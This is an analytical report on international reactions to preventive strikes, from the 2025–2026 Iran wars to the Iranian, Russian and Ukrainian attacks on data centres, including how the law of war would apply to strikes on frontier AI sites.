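Jordan condemned Israel's attack in June 2025, then shot down Iranian missiles and drones crossing its airspace towards Israel. It said it was protecting its own people, which was a fair reason because the weapons could have fallen on Jordanian towns. The interceptions still helped Israel, even though Jordan did not approve of its war.

Britain, France and Germany took no part in bombing Iran in 2025, but in August they started a procedure to restore UN sanctions on it, and the sanctions returned in September. France had seen no legal basis for the American strikes, yet within three months it had helped to increase the economic pressure on Iran. The three governments' statements about the bombing would not have been a good way to predict these actions. They had their own complaint against Iran, which was enriching far more uranium than a 2015 agreement allowed.

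In 2026 the same three governments again said jointly that they "did not participate in these strikes". Their statement covered only the opening strikes, and a government can stay out of those and still join in what it calls defence. Whether Britain continued to stay out is debatable. The legal scholar Aurel Sari soon published an analysis, "The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran", which is listed in Just Security's *U.S.-Israel-Iran War*. *GCC urges Iran to respond to peace efforts* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported that by November Britain was reinforcing the Gulf states' defences.

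Other governments approved of the attack but did not join it. NATO's secretary general and Canada had supported it from the start, yet a month later Trump was still complaining that NATO allies had not joined the fight. Madhani, Magdy and colleagues (2026), in *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting*, an Associated Press report, contrast this complaint with his praise for the Gulf states. Endorsing an attack requires very little of an ally, and Washington apparently could not get the allies that endorsed this one to send forces.

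The Gulf states had less choice about getting involved because they already hosted American bases. During the talks with Iran, Saudi Arabia announced that it would not let anyone use its airspace or territory for an attack. Madhani and colleagues report that the United States launched strikes on Iran from bases in the Gulf countries, without saying which ones. No Gulf government has said publicly whether it gave permission. Gulf air defences also fought alongside the Americans, and in the first days of the war Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American fighter jets, whose crews survived.

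Several states focused on mediation. Pakistan hosted talks between the United States and Iran in April 2026. It continued to carry messages between them after the June memorandum collapsed, as did Qatar, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. Oman, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also pressed for restraint. Mediation kept these governments useful to both sides and gave them a reason not to say who was right.

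Pakistan, Turkey and Saudi Arabia did not stay entirely out of the conflict. They agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all three, and Turkey's president signed the ratification in November, according to Gulf News' *UAE residents' update*. By then Pakistan was acting as a go-between for Iran and had also promised to help defend Saudi Arabia, which Iran's Yemeni allies were bombing.

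### The Gulf states in private

Journalists have reported a good deal about what Gulf rulers told Washington, but nearly all of it comes from anonymous officials. The accounts of what Saudi Arabia wanted before the war contradict one another.

Four people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs Saudi Arabia, telephoned Trump several times in the month before the war to argue for an attack. Saudi Arabia was publicly calling for diplomacy at the time. The crown prince reportedly warned that Iran would emerge stronger if the United States held back after assembling so large a force. His brother Khalid, the defence minister, had told American officials in January about the drawbacks of not attacking.

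The Saudi embassy denied the story in the only on-the-record statement anyone made about it. Israel National News quoted its spokesperson as saying that the kingdom had never lobbied Trump "to adopt a different policy". That could be literally true even if the story was accurate, provided Trump was already leaning towards an attack. Riyadh also had a strong reason to deny the story, because Iran had already begun to hit the kingdom. Anyone in Washington who wanted to share the responsibility for the war, however, had a reason to exaggerate the Saudi part in it.

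Madhani and colleagues heard nearly the opposite about the Gulf states in general. Their sources said these governments had complained privately about getting too little notice and about Washington ignoring their warnings that a war would devastate the region. Other Gulf rulers may have given those warnings, or the crown prince may have both wanted the attack and feared its consequences, but the evidence does not settle the question.

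There is better evidence for what several Gulf states wanted by late March. American, Gulf and Israeli officials told the Associated Press that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain did not want the war to end before Iran's leadership or its behaviour had changed. One Gulf diplomat said that the Emirates was pushing for a ground invasion, while Oman and Qatar favoured a diplomatic solution. L'Orient Today's *MBS reportedly encouraged Trump to continue war, NYT reports* relays American sources' claim that the Saudi crown prince had called the war a "historic opportunity". An Emirati minister's signed column in a state-linked newspaper is consistent with the unnamed officials' accounts. She wrote that a government like Iran's was no longer acceptable in the region.

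In May several news organisations reported that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had gone further than asking and had secretly bombed Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Saudi Arabia and UAE carried out secret attacks in Iran* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, cites two serving senior American officials and one former one. i24NEWS's *UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran* relays a later Wall Street Journal report that the Emirates carried out dozens of strikes, from the first days of the war until after the ceasefire. The Associated Press had written at the end of March that the Gulf states had not joined offensive strikes, so its sources either did not know about the attacks or were keeping them secret.

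Semafor's *Saudi, UAE reportedly conduct retaliatory attacks on Iran* (2026) notes that neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE confirmed or explicitly denied the strikes. Trump had said in March that both countries were fighting, along with Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait. He spoke on the record but is not a careful source, and the reports in May supported his claim only for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The strikes are fairly well established, since several newspapers reported them separately and neither government explicitly denied them, but their targets and dates are not.

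The secrecy was probably not aimed mainly at Iran, since Araghchi soon publicly accused the Emirates of direct involvement. According to Newstrends, which summarises a Reuters report, Saudi Arabia had privately warned Tehran that it would retaliate again if the attacks continued. But a public admission would have put more pressure on Iran to respond. Analysts also told the New York Times that joining a war on Israel's side could be controversial at home, though Semafor found citizens across the Gulf who supported retaliation.

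On 28 July Saudi Arabia joined the United States in striking pro-Iranian militias in Iraq, after more than 30 drone attacks on the kingdom in three days. This time the defence ministry confirmed Saudi involvement. The next day Prince Khalid, who had reportedly argued against restraint in January, told Vice President Vance that Saudi Arabia now wanted de-escalation and that Israel was pushing against it. Axios' *Saudi defense minister holds urgent meeting with Trump after Iraq strikes* (2026) attributes this account of the conversation to one unnamed source.

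On 1 August the crown prince told Trump he was concerned about plans for massive new strikes, according to two American officials and a third source in Axios' *MBS raises concerns over Trump's plans for massive Iran strikes* (2026). The third source said the crown prince urged Trump not to launch them. *Gulf unity frays as Iran war tests Hormuz strategy* (Ben Ari, 2026) described deep rifts among the Gulf states in July over diplomacy, military action and who should bear the cost.

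If these reports are right, the most influential Gulf ruler privately argued for an attack in February, for continuing it in March and against expanding it in August. An attacker that asks other governments for their views beforehand may get honest answers that are out of date five months into the war.

### When the retaliation reached the hosts

Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid in June 2025 was limited and came with advance warning. American and Qatari air defences stopped nearly all of the missiles, and nobody died. Qatar condemned the attack as a violation of its sovereignty, but its prime minister reportedly helped persuade Tehran to accept a ceasefire that same night. The other Gulf states also condemned Iran, ten days after they had condemned Israel. Their statements changed for a few days, but Qatar kept mediating and the Gulf states did not break with Iran.

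Iran retaliated on a much larger scale in 2026. It fired at every one of its Arab neighbours, and by the middle of May it had aimed almost 3,000 missiles and drones at the Emirates alone. The attacks damaged energy plants, airports, seaports and hotels, and Iranian drones also hit Amazon data centres. By then the attacks had killed at least 19 civilians in the Gulf countries. Araghchi insisted that Iran was aiming only at American forces, but people living near the damaged hotels had little reason to believe him.

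This pushed the hosts towards the attackers. H. A. Hellyer of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, said in its *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026) that the Emiratis had made clear early on that they did not want the war. He thought Iran's first strikes on them changed how they saw the whole region. Saudi Arabia had maintained better relations with Iran for several years before the war, but within hours of the first missiles it called on the world to take "all necessary and decisive measures" against Tehran.

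Iran presumably hoped that its neighbours would press Washington to stop, but in March several of them pressed it to continue. The Saudis pressed for restraint in August, when Trump was considering strikes on Iranian energy targets and Iran was threatening to hit energy plants in the Gulf in return. Araghchi had warned his Saudi counterpart that any country that cooperated in an attack would face a response. It looks as if the Gulf states were angry about the damage they had already suffered but became more careful when they faced something worse. Five months of war without a victory had also given them other reasons to want it over, so the threat may not fully explain the change.

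Retaliating in secret may have helped Saudi Arabia. Iran launched more than 105 missiles and drones at the kingdom in the last week of March, and far fewer in early April after the Saudi strikes and private contacts that Reuters described. But the general ceasefire began on 8 April, and the fighting may already have been easing everywhere.

By autumn the Gulf governments were quick to blame Iran. When a drone attack in Kuwait killed two Italian technicians in late November, Iran denied responsibility and offered to cooperate in a joint investigation. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia held it responsible anyway, according to Arab News' *Kingdom leads Arab condemnation of deadly drone attack on Kuwait*. The Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan also condemned the attack, though Qatar called for a return to dialogue as well.

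In November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab states, demanded at the Security Council that Iran pay full compensation for its attacks on them (Massoud, *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*, 2026). *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expected every economy in the group except Oman's to shrink in 2026. The United States and Israel had started the war that caused these losses, but demanding compensation from the United States would have meant quarrelling with the country that was defending the Gulf states.

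The war still damaged the Gulf states' confidence in American protection. They had accepted the American bases as a defence against Iran, but the bases gave Iran a reason to attack them. The Emirates responded by moving closer to the United States and Israel, which sent them missile defences. Saudi Arabia sought extra protection from Pakistan and Turkey, and Oman argued that the region should make its own security arrangements. In early November a senior Emirati official said the country was optimistic about a diplomatic breakthrough but remained prepared for escalation (Arab News, *UAE says hoping for breakthrough yet ‘braced for the worst’*, 2026).

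### What Russia and China gave Iran

Russia and China condemned both attacks, but neither fought for Iran. Nine months into the 2026 war, only allied armed groups such as the Houthis and Hezbollah were openly fighting alongside Iran.

Iran had some claim on Russian help. It had supplied attack drones for Russia's war in Ukraine, and in January 2025 the two countries had signed a partnership treaty. The treaty forbids each side to assist a state that attacks the other, but it does not oblige either to defend the other. After the American strikes of June 2025, President Putin received Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Moscow and called the attack unprovoked aggression. A few days earlier, Putin had said that Iran had not asked for military help and had mentioned that many people from Russia and other former Soviet countries lived in Israel. Israel had also assured him that the Russian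 staff at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant would be safe. Russia offered to mediate and, with China and Pakistan, proposed a Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire.

China helped Iran most by buying the bulk of its oil exports, at a discount, which gave Iran money that American sanctions were meant to block. China also bought a great deal of oil from the Arab states on the Gulf, so Iran hurt its best customer when it closed the Strait of Hormuz. Russia sells oil, so it had less to fear from high prices, but it coordinated its output with Saudi Arabia and did not want to lose that relationship.

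Neither Russia nor China vetoed Resolution 2817, even though it condemned Iran and not the countries that had attacked Iran first. Both had condemned the American and Israeli attack, so they hardly saw Iran as the main culprit. They probably let the resolution pass because they had partners among the states that Iran was bombing, and a veto would have offended all of them.

In October 2026 the Gulf states asked Russia to urge Iran to stop its attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Calls on Russia to Play Role in Stopping Attacks by Iran* (2026). Iran's ambassador to Pakistan welcomed Russian and Chinese diplomacy to end the war in Yemen. Both sides could still hope for help from Russia and China, which would have been harder if either country had entered the war.

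Neither government has fully explained its restraint, so we can only infer the reasons from what each stood to lose. Russia was already at war in Ukraine, and both would have risked fighting the United States for a country they had no treaty obligation to defend. They may also have secretly given help, such as intelligence or components. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates kept a bombing campaign out of the news for weeks, and that kind of help is easier to hide. China hosted Trump in November. That same month, an Iranian lawmaker threatened to break the American naval blockade with Iran's own forces.

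## The attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, these were the first documented deliberate attacks on commercial cloud data centres in a military operation. In September Russia bombed data centres in Kyiv, and in October Ukraine bombed data centres in Russia.

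An attacker could use the same weapons against a frontier AI project, and the buildings would look much the same. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and nobody has shown that any of these sites was training a frontier model. The closest are two of the Russian sites, which the Council on Foreign Relations article describes as serving both ordinary cloud customers and AI. Most governments had taken a position on these wars long before anyone hit a data centre, so it is hard to tell what they thought of the choice of target.

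### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

AWS first told its customers that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. On 2 March it said drones had struck two of its buildings in the Emirates and another had landed near a building in Bahrain, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reported. AWS mentioned the conflict in the Middle East but did not name Iran.

The outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, according to Fortune (2026). According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), AWS said that government bodies also relied on the damaged services.

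Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The wording, at least in translation, leaves open whether Iran knew that the site had a military role or was trying to find out. Fortune notes that the US military uses AWS, and that some of its intelligence work there involves Claude, Anthropic's AI model. UNIDIR found no public information on whether these particular buildings were supporting military operations. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, says it isn't clear that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site.

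In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. The Guards gave a different kind of reason from Iran's earlier one, saying they had warned that they would attack American technology companies if assassinations continued, and they threatened to punish the companies they had named "much more severely", according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

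In July Iran again claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, this time in response to an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. The AWS status page did not confirm the strike, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's Bahrain service had already been unavailable since April, so a strike would have disrupted less.

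AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers can spread their data across zones in case one is lost. The attacks in Bahrain damaged more than one zone, which the system could not withstand. On 15 September AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. In the Emirates it could not restore anything held only in one of its three zones. It promised further news about Bahrain in early 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a reprint of a Reuters report.

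Iran also threatened sites it had not yet attacked, including Stargate UAE, an enormous AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its first tenant. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Data centres in Ukraine and Russia

Russia carried out more attacks. On 23 September a strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. Two days later another damaged a Datagroup data centre in a Kyiv office building. On 26 September a third forced Cosmonova to shut down its site, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Russia's defence ministry used the phrase ‘mandatory digital detox’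 to describe attacks on sites run by Omega Telecom and the large mobile operator Kyivstar, which it said had supplied fast internet to Ukrainian troops, as Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reported.

The ministry gave a military reason for nearly every target. Sputnik, a Russian state news service, reported in *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) that the ministry said De Novo, a data centre Russia struck at the end of September, processed and stored information for the Ukrainian armed forces. The ministry even said that a data centre belonging to the bank UkrSibbank had handled intelligence. The reports of these statements contain no evidence for them.

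Some of the claims may be true, since an army at war uses whatever networks are available. But Russian commentators were also interested in the civilian damage. The newspaper Argumenty i Fakty quoted an adviser to a Russian military academy who counted disruption to banks and payments among the effects on Ukraine's economy.

The Russian attacks continued into the winter. On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data centre, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). On 2 December Russia said that its drones had hit a data centre in the city of Dnipro that was helping the Ukrainian army process satellite images, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The regional governor mentioned only a damaged office building, and the Russian site 7info acknowledged that it had no independent confirmation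 that this was the data centre.

Ukraine first hit Yandex, the Russian internet company, on 8 October. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres and added, "We responded to them," but would not give all the details (UNN, *They struck our data centers, so we responded*, 2026). Yandex said that its site at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, had stopped completely and that part of its Kaluga site was disabled. By 11 October a third site, near Vladimir, was also offline (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026), leaving Yandex with one undamaged data centre in Russia.

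People had trouble using the services of major banks, grocery chains and electronics shops, as well as the websites of Russian Railways and state media, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*. No employees were injured in the first two strikes.

The three sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips. Nobody has published a count of the surviving chips. Russia would struggle to replace any it lost, because the United States restricts their sale. The attacks therefore probably did more harm to Russian AI than the same damage would do to an American company. The sites were still small by frontier standards. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga site's capacity at 63 megawatts, and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 80 times as much.

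Ukraine then attacked a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo. Sberbank confirmed the attack but said all its services were working normally, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026). By the end of October, the attacks had also affected facilities linked to the social media company VK and the Russian tax service.

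### When a data centre is a lawful target

In war, attackers may aim only at military objectives. Under the test UNIDIR sets out, the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that serves both civilians and armed forces can meet this test. Even then, the attacker may not go ahead if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain.

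The test is difficult to apply to cloud computing. A cloud company can move work between buildings and across borders, so the Pentagon's use of AWS does not show that a particular building in Bahrain was doing any of the Pentagon's work. An attacker would need to know what was running there, and the owner may be the only one who does.

Backups also complicate the assessment of military advantage. When Russia damaged Datagroup's site in September, the company kept all its services running from elsewhere, so it is hard to see what Russia gained. UNIDIR says that the assessment must not depend on whether backups exist. This helps attackers, who can seldom know what backups there are. But the test refers to the circumstances at the time, and a working backup is surely one of them. If UNIDIR is right, an attacker could lawfully destroy a building whose loss would make no difference to the enemy.

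Lawyers also disagree about which civilian harms an attacker must count. Deaths, injuries and wrecked civilian buildings plainly count, but a day without card payments or the permanent loss of business records may not. Much of the damage from the Gulf and Russian attacks was of this disputed kind, so whether it counts could decide whether an attack was proportionate.

Russia's claims about military internet traffic and Iran's first explanation are the kind of argument the test requires, whether or not the facts support them. Zelensky's explanation is not, because he said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that both countries have joined forbids reprisals against civilian property. Ukraine may well have had a military case against Yandex that it chose not to publish. Iran's later explanations have the same weakness as Zelensky's, since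 an assassination or an attack on a power plant does not make an Amazon building a military objective.

UNIDIR leaves open two questions that would matter to an AI developer. One is whether data can itself be a military objective, in which case an attacker might destroy a building because of the data it stores. The other is whether civilian staff who keep a shared data centre running are taking a direct part in the fighting and would therefore lose their legal protection from attack.

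Lawyers usually take the word "purpose" in the test to mean intended future use, so an attacker could claim that a half-trained model was going to serve the enemy's army. It would need evidence of an actual plan, since almost any capable AI system could be useful to an army. Even if the building met the test, that would only make it a permissible target during a war, and a state that attacked it in peacetime would still have to justify starting a war.

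### Governments and the United Nations

Governments seem to have said very little about the data centres specifically. The Gulf states and the UN Security Council condemned Iran's bombardment as a whole, of which the damage to Amazon was a small part. What Gulf rulers told Amazon or Washington about the sites is not public.

Lithuania's prime minister was more direct and wanted more attacks like those on Yandex to protect elections, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*. Zelensky had suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but researchers said that the data behind this claim showed Yandex's web crawlers, which collect pages for its search engine. So a government in the European Union and NATO endorsed attacks on a civilian company's data centres, at least partly for a benefit that may not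 have existed.

Ukraine had given a weak legal reason for the attacks, but Lithuania regards Russia as a threat to its existence and had supported Ukraine throughout the war. Lithuania's response is therefore not evidence of a general European view.

China's position is less clear. The Global Times had objected to treating computing infrastructure as a strategic threat. In late September, Xinhua, China's main state news agency, reported Russia's attacks on the Kyiv data centres without criticising them, in a few paragraphs based entirely on what the Russian defence ministry had said. This suggests that Beijing had little wish to apply the Global Times principle to Russia, though a short news item is not a statement of policy.

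UNIDIR warned that if an army keeps its data and computing in a neutral state, its enemy may feel compelled to strike there. UNIDIR called this risk theoretical, but something close to it had already happened. When Iran attacked the AWS sites in the Emirates, the Emirati government was publicly calling itself a bystander, although it hosted American forces and so was not fully neutral.

Several other countries now have some reason to think about attacks on data centres. Before the September attacks, MiroHost had reserved backup computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All three belong to NATO, so a Russian strike on servers there could start a much larger war. Russian companies are considering sites in Belarus and in Kazakhstan, which has no comparable protection. There are no reports that Russia or Ukraine has bombed a data centre in any of these countries.

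The UN's practical work has been slow and voluntary. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have started drafting guidelines for companies that supply AI to armed forces, and UNIDIR suggested that a new UN forum on digital security could discuss how to protect infrastructure that civilians and armies share. UNIDIR also asked whether host governments might have to separate military computing from civilian computing. That would protect bank customers, but attackers would then know which building the army was using. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), an expert described as a UN adviser said that the attacks in Ukraine should make Europe reconsider where it builds its AI sites.

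### Companies and their customers

AWS responded mainly by advising customers to move their work out of the Middle East. Futurism reports that it strongly recommended this within days of the first attack. Most customers in Bahrain had moved before the April damage. Delo reports that AWS stopped charging for services in the affected areas. AWS also said it would replace damaged equipment and remained committed to customers in both countries.

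Amazon has warehouses, staff and government contracts around the world, so it had good commercial reasons to avoid publicly arguing about who was to blame. But moving thousands of customers to other regions weakened the Gulf as a place to keep data more than condemning Iran would have. Those customers may not move back when the war ends.

The attacks did much less harm where companies had prepared. Stokel-Walker (2026), in a Scientific American article published in Ukrainian by Interfax-Ukraine, reports that the destruction of MiroHost's building affected only about one customer in 20 because the company had reserve capacity abroad. Another Kyiv data centre, Parkovyi, had closed permanently by 1 October, but its clients' data was already on backup sites in the European Union, according to UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026). Ukrainian companies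 had by then been at war for more than four years, whereas Amazon's customers in the Gulf had been at war for a day when its data centres there were attacked.

Russian companies had fewer options because Russian law requires a lot of data to stay in the country (Mint, 2026). Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity was already in use and that some businesses had begun moving work abroad, though the scale was unclear. A consultant quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) said these businesses wanted backup sites and were not relocating altogether.

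President Putin ordered private Russian data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the state asked. On 21 October the digital development ministry issued advice on protecting data centres with nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground construction. A Russian investor told Kommersant that such measures would add 5–10% to the cost of a site, compared with a possible loss of 87% of its value. Ordinary nets and walls might stop a drone, but they would not have protected Datagroup from a ballistic missile.

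Data centre owners elsewhere can do less to defend themselves. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law usually forbids them to jam or shoot down drones without official permission. They can build screens around generators and cooling equipment, but they depend on the host government for active defence. A company choosing where to build must therefore consider the host country's air defences and enemies as well as the price of electricity.

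### Insurers, investors and the Emirati campus

Ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover against attack. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Semafor report of 1 April 2026 that the cost of war insurance in the Gulf had risen by 1,900%, to 20 times its earlier level. That figure is for war insurance in general and dates from the second month of the war, a week before the ceasefire. The increase for data centres could be quite different, and some of it may not have lasted.

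Such increases affect everyone in the area. An Emirati company with no connection to the American military would still have to pay more because its neighbour's building might be the target of a drone attack.

The largest investment at stake was the AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had spent years persuading Washington to sell it the best AI chips, and President Trump attended the unveiling of the plans in May 2025. The campus was to use 5 gigawatts of power, and OpenAI was eventually to take a fifth of the capacity. *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by MSN, reports that OpenAI still had not signed a lease by September 2026. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

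The attacks are an obvious reason for the delay but may not be the only one, since OpenAI's American projects compete for the same money and chips. There is slightly stronger evidence that the attacks affected the Emirati government's plans. Reuters reported in September that the government was revising the plan because of the Iranian attacks, and was considering spreading the facilities out, putting some underground and building them to withstand explosions. Iran therefore seems to have changed the design of a future frontier site that it had threatened but not attacked, though there is no sign that the Emirates intends to give the project up.

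## What the cases share, and where an AI project differs from a weapons programme

The table compares eleven episodes, three of which stopped short of an attack. "Warning" means what other governments knew beforehand, and "penalty" means what they did to the attacker afterwards.

| Case | Target's strength | Openness | Warning | Public reaction | Private reaction | Penalty | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
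| China, 1963–64 (no attack) | Poor; no bomb until October 1964; Soviet treaty | Secret talks | Moscow and Taiwan knew | None | Moscow evasive; Taiwan eager | None | None |
| China, 1969 (no attack) | Small nuclear arsenal | Hints and threats | Moscow asked Washington | Washington mildly concerned | Nixon wanted China to survive | None | None |
| North Korea, 1994 (no attack) | Seoul within artillery range | Strike plan in reserve | Seoul learned late, by its president's account | South Korea backed sanctions | President Kim says he refused to join a war | None | None |
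| Iraq, 1981 | No nuclear weapons; already at war with Iran | Admitted within two days | None | Unanimous condemnation | US leaders more understanding | Short delay of jets; loss of IAEA aid | None at the time |
| Syria, 2007 | No nuclear weapons | Israel silent until 2018 | Washington knew | Near silence | Bush approved | None | None |
| Iran, Stuxnet | No nuclear weapons | Never officially admitted | None known | Near silence | Several Arab leaders wanted Iran stopped | None | Probably against banks, perhaps an oil company |
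| Iran, 2025 | No nuclear weapons; many missiles | Admitted at once | Washington knew of Israel's plan | Divided | Little known | None of any weight | Missiles at Israel and a US base in Qatar |
| Iran, 2026 | The same, after heavy losses | Admitted at once | Gulf states complained of short notice | Most allies avoided a verdict | Gulf rulers divided and changeable | None of any weight | Missiles and drones at Arab neighbours; strait closed |
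| Gulf data centres, 2026 | Small states under US protection | Iran claimed some attacks | None known at first | Condemned as part of a wider bombardment | Not known | None specific to the sites | Part of a wider war |
| Kyiv data centres, 2026 | No nuclear weapons; Western support | Russia announced them | None known | Very little | Not known | None beyond earlier sanctions | Ukraine hit Yandex |
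| Russian data centres, 2026 | Nuclear-armed | Ukraine admitted them | None known | Very little; Lithuania approved | Not known | None | More Russian strikes |

No outside government imposed a heavy penalty for any of these attacks. The worst penalties followed Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, when Israel received some jets a few months late and lost technical help from the IAEA. Even Iraq was slow to seek revenge. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Libya wanted to retaliate by bombing Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest.

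Other governments and international bodies often treated the attacked country more harshly than its attacker. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council, European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran, and in 2026 the Council condemned Iran without condemning the states that had attacked it. A strike could also discourage suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, write that strikes sometimes stigmatise a nuclear programme, and give France's refusal to help Iraq's programme after 1981 as an example. France kept arming Iraq, so the stigma did not extend far beyond the reactor. Iraq, which had let inspectors in, was the only target the Council said deserved redress.

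How isolated the target was, and how much other governments depended on the attacker, fit the reactions in more of the cases than whether the attacker admitted the strike, which explains little of the difference. The attackers of Iran admitted what they had done, and most Western allies still avoided calling it illegal. Israel or the United States carried out all five of the attacks on nuclear programmes in the table, so it is hard to separate the effects of their conduct from the effects of their power.

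Officials were often more sympathetic to the attacker in private than in public, as Haig was in 1981. Khrushchev was an exception and would not discuss force against China even in private.

### Why a government may welcome an attack and not say so

A small calculation can explain much of the gap between public and private positions. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a government is glad that an attack has set back a rival's project. Once the attack is over, the government enjoys the delay whatever it says, so the value of the delay has no bearing on whether it should speak. Only the costs and rewards of speaking count. Say that the attacker's favour is worth 5 to a government that endorses the attack. Penalties from the target's friends and from angry voters cost 12, and the risk of retaliation costs 4. The precedent costs another 3, because a hostile neighbour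 might one day quote the endorsement. Compared with silence, endorsement is worth

5 − 12 − 4 − 3 = −14.

The government would keep quiet even if the delay were worth 1,000 to it.

The attacker's favour would have to be worth 19 for endorsement to be as attractive as silence. The favour of a powerful attacker that punishes its critics and rewards its friends might be worth that much. This could help explain why Canada and Australia endorsed the 2026 attack on Iran within hours, although their leaders may simply have agreed with it.

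Before an attack the calculation changes, because a government's help may affect whether the attack succeeds. Suppose success is worth 100 to it. Helping is riskier than speaking, so the penalty rises to 20 and retaliation to 25. The favour earned rises to 10, and the precedent still costs 3. If *p* is the amount by which help raises the chance of success, helping is worth

100*p* + 10 − 20 − 25 − 3 = 100*p* − 38.

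The government should help only if doing so raises the chance of success by more than 0.38. An increase of 0.3 gives a result of −8, and an increase of 0.5 gives +12.

A government could therefore refuse to join an attack, privately welcome it afterwards and say nothing in public, all without changing its mind. An attacker should also expect less help when it is strong enough to act alone, and more help from partners that control something essential to the attack.

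A government that disliked an attack would also keep quiet if criticising the attacker would do it more harm than good. So the near silence after the raid on Syria does not show that the world secretly welcomed it, though Fuhrmann says some people concluded that it did.

The calculation treats a government as a single person, which is wrong in a case like 1981, when Haig and Weinberger reacted very differently. It also assumes that what a government says after one attack has no effect on the next one.

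### Which attacks states carry out

Attackers have mostly chosen to strike weaker states without nuclear weapons, so the mild penalties in the table are a poor guide to what would follow an attack on a great power.

The main statistical evidence on this choice comes from Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They compiled cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They tested which features of the two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

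Three features raised the likelihood of an attack: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and conflicting foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps interpret all three as signs that the attacker felt gravely threatened. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to hold states back. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases or how Fuhrmann and Kreps measured condemnation.

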